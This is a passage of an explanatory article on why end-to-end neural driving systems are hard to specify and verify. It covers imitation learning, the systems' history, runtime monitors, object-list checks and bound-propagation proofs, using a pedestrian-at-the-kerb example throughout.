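# Why End-to-End Driving Systems Are Hard to Verify, and the Case for Simple Safeguards Beneath Them

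## What is an end-to-end driving system?

An end-to-end driving system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into either a control command (steer, accelerate, brake) or a short planned path, with few or no hand-written driving rules in between. The older design, the modular stack, divides the work among separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, which pass results to one another through defined interfaces. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines end-to-end systems as fully differentiable programs that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or low-level control actions. "Differentiable" means that a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to any of the program's adjustable numbers would change the final output, and so can tune all of them together. Research papers call the trained network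 that chooses how the car moves the "policy"; a plainer name is the "learned driver".

The idea of end-to-end driving dates from the 1980s, but these systems have run in large numbers of privately owned cars only since 2024. They make a car's behaviour harder to check, and following one ordinary scene through both designs is the easiest way to see why.

### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, on a city street, and a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.

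*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages of the classical modular pipeline, which would handle a pedestrian walking into the car's path roughly as follows (the numbers are invented). A localisation layer locates the car on a map. The perception module takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a detected object: pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right of the car's path, walking left at 1.5 metres per second. The prediction module extends that motion and predicts that she will be in front of the car in two seconds, which is about when the car will get there. The planning module contains the rule for this case, perhaps that the car must stop at least 3 metres short of any pedestrian whose predicted path crosses its own. Stopping from 14 metres per second within the remaining 27 metres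 takes a steady deceleration of about 3.6 metres per second squared. The planning module outputs a trajectory with that deceleration, and the control module turns it into a brake command.

An engineer can inspect the log of this drive at each of those points. If the car braked late, the log shows whether the perception module placed the woman at 40 metres instead of 30, the prediction module predicted that she would wait at the kerb, or the planner applied a bad threshold to good inputs. If the 3-metre margin proves too small, the engineer can change it to 5, and the new margin will apply to every pedestrian the perception module detects.

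In the purest end-to-end version, a network takes in camera images as millions of brightness values. Its layers repeatedly multiply and sum these values using weights set in training, and the last layer outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. In this scene, the acceleration should be near minus 3.6. Tesla's cars work broadly this way, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI team. He says the system takes in raw video and outputs the next action, with no explicit step to detect vehicles or road boundaries.

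In an end-to-end system, an engineer can read the input pixels and the two output numbers. A computer can also log every value in between, but nobody assigned any of them the meaning "pedestrian" or "distance to pedestrian", and there is no 3-metre setting to edit. To make the car keep a wider margin, the developers have to change the training examples or the training objective, retrain the system, and test whether the margin grew and whether any other behaviour changed.

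Developers can recover some of the readability. Elluswamy says the same network can also output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or a plain-language explanation of its choice, which engineers use for debugging. He adds that the control actions are the only output that matters in the car. So even when the debugging screen shows a pedestrian correctly, the brake command may not have depended on her.

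### Why developers accept the trade

Elluswamy concedes that Tesla's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. Developers gave up that advantage partly because information is lost at the interfaces between modules. The perception module gives the planner an object's position and speed, but the interface probably has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone or has half turned back towards the kerb, so the planner never receives that information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes planners working from delayed or simplified abstractions that discard information present in the original sensor stream. Elluswamy calls the interface "lossy" and finds it especially hard to carry one module's uncertainty through to the next.

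Errors also compound. If perception misjudges the woman's walking speed by half a metre per second, a three-second prediction of her position is off by a metre and a half, which can be enough to place her at the edge of the lane instead of in it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to mismatched goals. The team that builds the detector tunes it for mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and locates objects across a whole dataset and gives no extra weight to the one pedestrian in the car's way. Training all the parts together optimizes each one for driving.

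Cars also encounter situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Elluswamy shows a car steering into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to entering the wrong lane, for every combination of visibility and traffic. In another of his clips, the car waits for the last of several chickens to finish crossing. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out more generally that the set of possible driving scenarios is effectively unbounded, so engineers can spend years adding special cases without covering them all.

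It is less clear how much safer these advantages make driving. Elluswamy's company chose the clips he shows. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular stacks by 2024–2025, but their paper is a preprint that plainly favours end-to-end systems. Guan and colleagues warn that progress in architecture is hard to interpret unless researchers compare systems on consistent benchmarks. The argument about lost information shows that a modular stack's performance has a limit, but not whether a given end-to-end system exceeds it.

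### How the network learns to drive

Most end-to-end systems start from imitation learning. Developers record people driving and store the recording as pairs: what the sensors registered at moment i, written oᵢ, and what the driver did, written aᵢ. Training then searches for the network weights, θ, that bring the network's output F(oᵢ; θ) as close as possible to the human's action over the whole recording:

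minimise over θ: Σ ℓ( F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

The formula comes from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017). The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between the network's output and the driver's action. In their system, it is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. If a recording shows a woman stepping off a kerb and the driver braking at 3.6 metres per second squared, but the network outputs only 1.0 for those frames, the loss is large. Backpropagation, an algorithm that traces an error back through the layers, then adjusts the weights so that the next output is closer to the driver's. The formula has no term for pedestrians, so the network brakes for this woman only because people in the recordings braked in scenes whose pixels were similar enough.

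Good drivers seldom make the mistakes a network would need to recover from, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovery. If a network trained on these recordings drifts slightly, the car can end up in situations that the training data barely cover, an example of distribution shift. To address this, Codevilla and colleagues injected disturbances into the steering while an expert drove, then trained the network on the expert's corrections but not on the disturbances.

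Reinforcement learning trains the network with a score, called a reward, instead of a recorded answer. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that earn a reward more likely. It might, for example, be rewarded for progress along the route without a collision. In 2023, Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driving result from reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation, and they cautioned that such simple rewards may encourage risky behaviour. Practice has since changed, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method in which the network first learns to handle everyday traffic by imitation, then trains with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic.

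### The vocabulary of checking

Engineers use a few specific terms when assessing whether either kind of system is safe. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "stop at least 3 metres short of any pedestrian in the lane". Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof, analysis or test. Validation means showing that a system which meets its specification is also safe and useful in the real world. A car that stops short of every pedestrian but also brakes hard for every life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster could pass verification against that rule and still fail validation. Verification and validation both apply within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive.

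A driving system can be tested in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and compares the network's output with what the human did, without letting the output move the car. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car, which changes what its sensors register next. Suppose the learned driver brakes half a second late for the woman at the kerb. In the open-loop test, the following frames still come from the recording, in which the human braked on time, so the delay counts only as a brief mismatch. In the closed-loop test, the car has travelled another 7 metres without slowing and now has to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 3.6. Elluswamy told his audience that a model trained on a large amount of driving data can score very well in open loop and still drive worse than you would expect from its score.

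### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32 grid of camera brightness values, an 8-by-32 grid from a laser range finder, and one unit recording whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. Twenty-nine hidden units linked these to 45 direction outputs, from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images because gathering enough real ones was impractical. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

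Training took half an hour, whereas the university's vision and navigation groups had needed many months of programming to reach a similar standard. More important for the woman at the kerb, the network drove no noticeably worse when Pomerleau fed it a range-finder image with no obstacles in it. Its task was to follow a road, and training had given little weight to the sensor that measured obstacles directly. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned to steer from a human driver in under five minutes, an early case of imitation learning.

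Progress after that was slow. In 2004 DAVE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, trained a small radio-controlled car to drive through a junk-filled alley, but it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. The chip company NVIDIA took up the idea in 2015, when success was "far from assured", according to its later paper *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe the resulting system, called DAVE-2 or PilotNet, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars.

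DAVE-2 drove using a single front-facing camera. Its network had 9 layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters, and was trained on data from about 72 hours of human driving. During data collection, two extra cameras to the left and right recorded off-centre views, which the team paired with steering that would bring the car back to its lane. The team tested the system in a closed-loop simulator and then on public roads. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, and it covered 10 miles of a divided highway without intervention.

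The 98% figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed for its simulator, 98% means one takeover every five minutes. The network's only output was the curvature of the turn, so it could not brake. Bojarski and colleagues listed methods to verify the network's robustness among the work still to do.

A year later, Codevilla and colleagues explained precisely why turns were missing. At a junction, the same image is compatible with going left, right or straight on, so the image alone doesn't determine the correct steering. They gave the network a second input, a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", which a passenger or a navigation system could supply. In one version, the command selects one of several output branches, each specialised for one manoeuvre. The network also controlled acceleration and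 braking, and they tested it in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale truck.

*Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) brought the modules back, but inside the network. Its system, UniAD, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (which patches of ground other road users will fill) and planning, all trained to improve the final plan. The parts communicate through queries, which are sets of learned numbers that can each come to represent one road user or one stretch of lane. In a conventional stack, the prediction module works from finished boxes and a detailed map. According to the paper's supplement, UniAD's prediction part works from the queries and a learned top-down picture of the scene. An engineer can decode a box and a predicted path for a pedestrian at the kerb, but the next part receives the learned numbers rather than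 the decoded box. The evidence for UniAD's driving was also thin at first, because its developers had validated it only in open loop, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out.

*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two designs that came after UniAD. VAD replaced image-like scene maps with faster vector descriptions, and VADv2 assigned probabilities to the entries in a large vocabulary of possible plans.

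Guan and colleagues observe that the term "end-to-end" is now overloaded. It covers both direct camera-to-steering networks like DAVE-2 and systems that contain learned object lists, maps, occupancy grids and even safety filters. In all of these systems, training ties the parts to the final driving behaviour. Modular stacks have also contained neural networks for years, usually in perception. End-to-end and modular systems therefore differ by degree, in how far training reaches across the boundaries between parts and in how much of what crosses those boundaries a person can read and edit.

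Vision-language-action models are the latest type of end-to-end driving system. They take in images and text and produce driving actions, often with a written account of the reasoning. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA outputs everything as text, according to the reading list *Motion Planning & End-to-End VLM-Based Driving*. Faced with the woman at the kerb, such a model might print "pedestrian entering the lane, slowing down" before the brake command. Guan and colleagues complain that earlier surveys paid too little attention to whether the language improves closed-loop driving or only the explanations.

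### The move into production cars

In its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, Tesla said it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Customers began to receive version 12 in January 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the network replaced the entire driving stack, but Tesla claimed this only for city streets in the release notes, and Fortune (2025) dates the full switch to the end of September 2024. By June 2026, Tesla was shipping its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and running robotaxis without a human supervisor in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Elluswamy's *Building Foundational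 Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

Other companies are also pursuing end-to-end driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the British firm Wayve as training one model for the whole driving task. Nebot and Berrio Perez name Rivian's partnership with Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz's with NVIDIA among those planning supervised end-to-end driving in passenger cars from 2026.

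When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12, he stressed that it had no line of code for roundabouts, unlike version 11. InsideEVs reported that on the same drive the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping completely. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at such signs, according to data Tesla had analysed. The network had most likely copied human drivers. An engineer could have looked for the code that handled stop signs in version 11, but version 12 had no line of code for the legal duty to stop, and in nearly all the human examples the driver did not stop completely.

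## Why can't a safety rule be checked against camera images?

Most drivers would accept this rule: if a pedestrian is in the path and within stopping distance, brake. To make it a specification, an engineer replaces each phrase with something measurable. Let d be the distance to the pedestrian along the car's path, y her sideways distance from the middle of that path, v the car's speed, and b the hardest deceleration that the brakes and the road surface allow. The car travels a distance vt during its response time t, and then needs v²/2b to stop. With w for half the width of the path and m for a safety margin, the rule becomes:

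if |y| ≤ w and d ≤ vt + v²/2b + m, then decelerate at b

Suppose the car approaching the woman at the kerb is travelling at 14 metres per second, responds in half a second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 7 metres before the brakes act and another 14 while stopping. With a 3-metre margin, the rule applies once she is in the path and no more than 24 metres away. At 30 metres the rule does not yet apply, although a good driver would already be slowing down.

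Only four of these quantities vary: d, y, v and b. In a modular stack, the planner receives them as numbers, so an engineer can check the planner on its own, even by brute force. If each quantity is recorded at 256 levels, there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and a computer that tests a million per second would finish in 72 minutes. Algebra is quicker and also covers values between the 256 levels.

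### The missing set of images

An end-to-end network receives brightness values instead of d and y. A small colour image of 200 by 66 pixels has 39,600 of these values, three per pixel, one for each colour. Each value has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^39,600 possible images, or roughly 10^95,366. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. Production cars have several cameras, each with far more pixels.

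Nobody can test that many images one by one, but size alone would not prevent a proof. The condition "d is at most 24 metres" also covers infinitely many values, and algebra can handle them all at once because the condition is a simple inequality. A proof about images needs an equally exact definition of the images it covers. Write X(d) for the set of all images that show a pedestrian in the path at distance d, and F(x) for the deceleration that the network outputs for image x. The rule is then:

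for every d within stopping distance, and every image x in X(d), F(x) = b

The last part is easy to check because it concerns a single output number, but nobody has a formula for X(d). If the woman puts on a red coat or opens an umbrella, hundreds of pixel values change, though she is still a pedestrian. A life-size photograph of her on a bus shelter, which should not count as a pedestrian, may produce nearly the same values as she does. Distance is just as hard to define. An adult 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres looks as tall as a child of 1.13 metres at 20 metres. If a parked car hides their feet, a single frame may not show which one is there, yet the rule requires braking only for the child.

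Skipping the definition and letting every pixel take any value does not work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) that the verifier then always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are images no camera would record, such as ones without texture.

Modular stacks have this problem too. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they have no ready answer. But the problem ends at the perception module's output, and engineers can check everything after that against rules about distances and speeds. In an end-to-end system, the problem extends from the camera to the brake command.

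### Using a second network as the definition

One substitute for a formula is a second network trained to recognise the condition in the rule. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network Audi developed, which takes in camera images and outputs the next point for the car to drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering left when the road bends sharply right, but they considered it "practically impossible" to express such a bend as constraints on pixels. So they trained a classifier on images labelled by whether the road bent that way. The classifier takes its input from the driving network's layers just before the output.

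The verifier then has the much smaller problem of finding any combination of values in those late layers that makes the classifier output "bends right" while the driving network outputs "steer left". The team limited the search to the range of values that the training images produced, and a monitor in the car would have to warn whenever a value left that range.

Under these conditions, they proved that the network could not suggest steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it would never suggest going straight on, which would also take the car off the road. They suspected the network itself was at fault.

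Any such proof covers only the images that the classifier recognises as meeting the condition. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image meets the condition but the classifier misses it, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This figure can mislead when the danger is rare. Suppose one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian within stopping distance, and the classifier misses a tenth of those. Then γ is one in ten thousand and the guarantee holds with probability 99.99%, even though the proof leaves out a tenth of the frames that show a pedestrian within stopping distance.

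### Specifying the whole car instead

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose to avoid the problem. A formal verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. If nobody can write the property for the perception part, they suggest writing it for the whole system. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), give an example for an automatic emergency braking system that gets its information from a camera and a neural network:

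always: if the car is moving, its distance to every object is greater than Δ

Here Δ is a minimum safe distance. The property is not defined in terms of pixels, and it suits end-to-end driving well because the network makes up most of the driving software.

But the difficulty has moved to the model of the environment, which must now include everything that affects what the camera records. The 2016 paper acknowledges that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables. Engineers usually handle an unknown environment with a loose model that allows more behaviour than is possible, but here that would produce too many false bug reports to be useful. The property also needs assumptions about other people, since no car travelling at 14 metres per second can keep its distance from someone who jumps out 5 metres ahead. Seshia and colleagues recommend assumptions that the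 car can monitor while driving, but monitoring an assumption about pedestrians again requires a pedestrian detector.

The 2018 paper connects scenes with images more precisely. It describes a scene by its meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and adds a procedure that renders this description as an image. X(d) is then exactly the set of images that the procedure can render from a scene with a pedestrian in the path at distance d. A real camera may record images that the procedure never produces, for example on a wet evening, and the definition doesn't cover those. Seshia and colleagues call the early work in this direction "very preliminary".

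*VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit built on the whole-system idea. It has no specification for the perception component, so it analyses that component in a closed loop against a rule for the complete system. Engineers describe the simulated environments in a programming language that can express probabilities. A tool like this can find a simulated street where the car hits the pedestrian. If it finds none, that is evidence about the simulated streets, but X(d) is still undefined for real cameras.

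### Writing the rule about embeddings

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap as a "fundamental mismatch". Specifications concern a few state variables such as position and speed, while learned systems work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network, called the encoder, calculates from an image, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The usual solution is to add a detector for each concept in the rule, but these detectors introduce their own errors, and more must be added whenever the rules mention something new.

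Their alternative, Embedding Temporal Logic, states the rule in terms of embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of the condition, and the encoder converts them into target embeddings. The condition counts as true when the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest target is at most a threshold, ε. Logical operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine these conditions over time. For the pedestrian rule, the reference images could show people close ahead in the car's path, and the specification would be:

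always: if the distance to the nearest reference embedding is at most ε, the car is braking

A monitor checks the safety rule as the car drives and raises an alert when the rule is broken. It proves nothing in advance about how the network will behave.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated car in a two-dimensional world and on robot arms, but not on road driving. They knew the simulated car's true position, so they could check each alert against it. For the condition "close to the obstacle", the monitor agreed with the true position in 96.5% of time steps. The car was probably far from the obstacle most of the time, which would make this figure high even if the monitor were poor at detecting closeness. The monitor missed 6% of the time steps in which the car was close, and 31% of its detections were false. On real recordings of robot arms, it got the order of the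 steps right in four episodes out of five.

Choosing ε requires example runs labelled with when the condition was true. One of the paper's two methods is designed to avoid missed detections. For each labelled run, it finds the largest embedding distance at which the condition still held, then sets ε high enough to cover about 90% of the runs. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of catching every moment in a new run when the condition is true. In a test where the car had to reach a goal, this method raised the share of true moments detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The 90% guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

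The method does define X(d), in a sense, as all images whose embeddings lie within ε of a reference. Whether these are the right images depends on the encoder. It might place two photographs of the same street, one with a pedestrian and one without, closer together than photographs of pedestrians on two different streets. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts, and that people cannot yet fully interpret the resulting conditions. Like the classifier for the Audi network, the embedding is a learned estimate of the set, and checking its accuracy requires labelled data.

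### What an object list adds

Engineers could instead apply the pedestrian rule to the list of objects that many end-to-end systems can also output, rather than to pixels.

This would work if the planner used only the list. In many end-to-end systems, however, one set of layers produces the list and another produces the path, both from the same internal numbers. Training can make both outputs accurate on the recorded data even if the network brakes only because the car was already slowing down, since in most recordings that is a good predictor of what the human driver does next.

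Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found this kind of separation in vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. They trained the models on about 50,000 samples of real driving. They then replaced the driving decision in a model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and had the model plan its path. Its closed-loop score over three seconds fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. When they swapped the camera images for contradictory ones, the score was 92.27. A model trained without any images or reasoning scored 92.54. All these models also received the car's speed, recent positions and route as text. Without that text, a model with images and reasoning scored 79.19.

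In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still correctly supported, for example, a left turn, while its planned path went right.

These experiments concern written reasoning, which is less precise than an object list. A model without images did as well as the others, so the test can't contain many moments when seeing mattered, and we can't infer from it how the models would respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road. But the experiments do show that a model can describe a scene correctly and still plan a path that has little to do with the description.

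Engineers can still use the list by comparing it with the finished path. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* with an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 candidate paths. A separate vision-language model listed facts about the scene, and simple code removed any path that conflicted with them, for example by passing within half a metre of a listed road user or crossing the stop line at a red light. The check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 on a difficult simulated benchmark.

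It is less certain that the facts caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues also ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. Checking paths against the facts beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, which includes zero. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval lay clearly above zero. So the check seems worth having when the facts are correct. They also fed the facts to a learned component that ranked the paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames, so the facts did influence it, but the paths it chose agreed with the facts in only about half of the frames.

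The explicit check can enforce the pedestrian rule with a few lines of code. If the list places the woman 20 metres ahead in the car's path, the code can reject every planned path that runs into her. An engineer can prove that it does so for any position the list can contain, whether or not the learned driver used the list. The check also records a reason for each intervention that people can look up afterwards.

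The difficulty of interpreting pixels is now confined to producing the list, which developers can at least measure against labelled images. On real images, the model used by Jain and colleagues failed to list 13% of road users within 20 metres and missed about a third of red lights. The check does not intervene for a pedestrian missing from the list. The stated fact matched the simulator's data in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the check changed the path. When every candidate path contradicted the facts, the system reverted to the planner's original choice, so even a perfect list would not have guaranteed that the car obeyed the rule.

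### Rules that are vague or conflict

Many traffic rules are imprecise, which would remain a problem even with perfect perception. British law, for example, makes it an offence to drive without due care and attention, defined as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to the details of a case afterwards, but an engineer has to choose numbers beforehand, such as a maximum of 30 km/h past parked cars when children are on the pavement. A car could keep to that limit and still be driving carelessly by a court's standard, so it would pass verification but fail validation.

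The pedestrian rule is also partly vague, because it is unclear whether a woman standing at the kerb with one foot in the road is "in the path". If the engineer sets w at 1.5 metres, she may be outside the path until she takes another step, and a car that waits for that step brakes later than it could have.

Other rules conflict. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane next to a solid centre line. The car cannot both stay on its side of the line and continue its journey. If a specification treats both requirements as absolute, the verifier will report a violation whatever the car does. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross the line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. To encode this exception, the engineer has to define "necessary" and "clear", and to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue.

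Engineers can rank the rules, so that avoiding a collision comes before respecting the line, which comes before making progress. They can also assign a penalty to each violation. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that formal specifications are typically yes-or-no statements, whereas machine learning uses costs and rewards, and they suggest specification languages that measure how well a system satisfies a rule. However, the average penalty over a million frames can fall even as the car breaks the pedestrian rule in three of them.

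Developers of both modular and end-to-end systems have to settle these questions. A modular team writes its answers into the planner, where a regulator can read them and object. A network trained by imitation learns whatever mix of behavior the recorded drivers showed, as with the rolling stops at stop signs, without anyone having to write the choice down.

### Requirements that cannot be divided among parts

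Engineers usually make a large system safe by dividing its requirements among its parts, as carmakers are expected to do under the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. If the woman steps into the path 30 metres ahead and the car must stop 3 metres short of her, it has 27 metres. Braking takes 14 metres. At 14 metres per second, the car covers the other 13 in about 0.9 seconds, so the brakes must take hold within that time. The engineers might allow 0.4 seconds for perception, 0.2 for prediction and planning, and 0.3 for the brakes to respond. Each team can then test its part against its limit, and if every part passes, the car stops in time.

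In an end-to-end network, a requirement such as "detect the pedestrian within 0.4 seconds" doesn't belong to any particular layer. Bojarski and colleagues designed the early layers of their camera-to-steering network to extract features and the later ones to act as a controller, but they noted that end-to-end training makes it impossible to draw a clean line between the two.

Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier on the late layers of the Audi network to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, but it did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had already discarded this information because it was unrelated to the output. An engineer could therefore hardly use those layers to check a requirement about neighbouring vehicles.

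Seshia and colleagues consider this kind of division necessary for verifying large systems, because a proof about each part is much smaller than a proof about the whole. They had derived constraints on a network's input from a rule for the whole car, but these constraints only showed where to look for counterexamples and were not a specification for the network. Later researchers have tried to provide such a specification with perception contracts, which set limits on a perception component's errors. But such a contract needs a component with an output such as "pedestrian, 24 metres", and a network that goes straight from pixels to a brake command has no such component.

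## What can mathematical proof show about a driving network?

A proof about a network needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and nobody has one for "every image that shows a pedestrian in the path". Engineers can instead define a smaller set of inputs exactly and calculate limits on the network's output for the whole set. The usual method is bound propagation, which carries a range of inputs through the network layer by layer.

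A network with two hidden units is enough to show the calculation. Its input, s, is a number from 0 to 1 that could stand for the strength of fog. Its output, y, could stand for how far the fog pushes the steering off course, with a safe limit of 0.8:

h₁ = ReLU(2s − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2s)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged.

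Suppose a tester tries only the two extremes. With no fog (s = 0), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so y is 0. In full fog (s = 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is again 0. The network passes both tests. But at s = ½, both hidden units are 0 and y is 1, which is over the limit. In fact, y is over the limit for every s between 0.4 and 0.6.

Bound propagation starts with the range of s, from 0 to 1. Then 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. The output is lowest if both units are 1 and highest if both are 0, so y must lie in [−1, 1]. The top of this range is above 0.8, so the method does not certify the network as safe, which is correct in this case.

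The bottom of the range is too low. The output never falls below 0, because h₁ and h₂ are never both 1 for the same s, but the calculation missed this by treating the two units separately. If the steering also had a lower limit of −0.5, the method would fail to prove that the network stays within it, although it does. Splitting the range of s at ½ solves this. For s between 0 and ½, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same result, and [0, 1] is the network's exact output range.

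A successful proof therefore covers all the inputs between the tested ones. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because either the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose, and it takes more calculation to find out which.

### From two units to millions

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes that choice for every unit, the network becomes a linear formula that can be analyzed with algebra, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of choices. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a verifier that searches these combinations and rules out many without trying each one. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the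 network.

The CROWN family of verifiers gives up exactness for speed. It encloses the bent graph of each ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below, and carries the lines through the network. In the toy network, the upper line for h₁ is s and the upper line for h₂ is 1 − s. The two units therefore add up to at most 1, so y cannot fall below 0. This gives the correct lower bound without splitting, because the lines preserve the relationship between the two units. Later versions adjust the slopes of the lines and split the problem where the bounds are loose.

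α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these techniques, won the latest annual competition for such tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks in the competition ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The DAVE-2 steering network, with about 250,000, falls within that range, but its size alone doesn't show that verifiers can handle it.

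But the organisers set networks of these sizes as problems, and a tool can run out of time on any of them. Many of the problems also cover very little. In one set, the tools have to show that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255, or one brightness step. The networks in that set are vision transformers, and the people who proposed the set cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones are too hard to verify.

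*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that verifiers that check small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but analyse only tiny fractions of the possible inputs. The largest network that Teuber and his co-authors had verified over its full range of inputs had 270 ReLUs.

### Why fog does not fit the usual method

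The neighbourhood in most of these proofs is a "ball" around one image. It contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount, ε. The verifier tries to prove that the network's output changes by at most a chosen amount, δ, anywhere in the ball.

Even this can be difficult for a camera network. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a toy car's Lego track from 112-by-112-pixel grey images. They set ε to 0.001 on a normalised brightness scale, which is about a quarter of one brightness step if the scale runs from 0 to 1. One tool's bounds still placed the centre of the track anywhere between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally. At 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image. Adding the robustness rule to the training objective barely changed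 the bounds.

Bukhari and colleagues interpret these loose bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but a stable network could also have loose bounds. Other verifiers might have settled the question, but they did not accept the network's design, returned an error or produced no result.

Even a tight result would not have covered fog or nightfall. Suppose darkness lowers the brightness of a white lane marking from 0.9 to 0.3. A ball that includes the night image must allow every pixel to change by 0.6, independently of the others. It then also contains images in which the marking has disappeared or a new one leads into the oncoming lane. No network could steer correctly for all of these images, so the proof would fail whether or not the network drives well at night. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) makes this argument and offers a smaller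 set of images instead.

They take two simulated images from exactly the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then define every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

For each camera position, the verifier now handles one unknown number, as in the toy network, instead of thousands of independent pixels.

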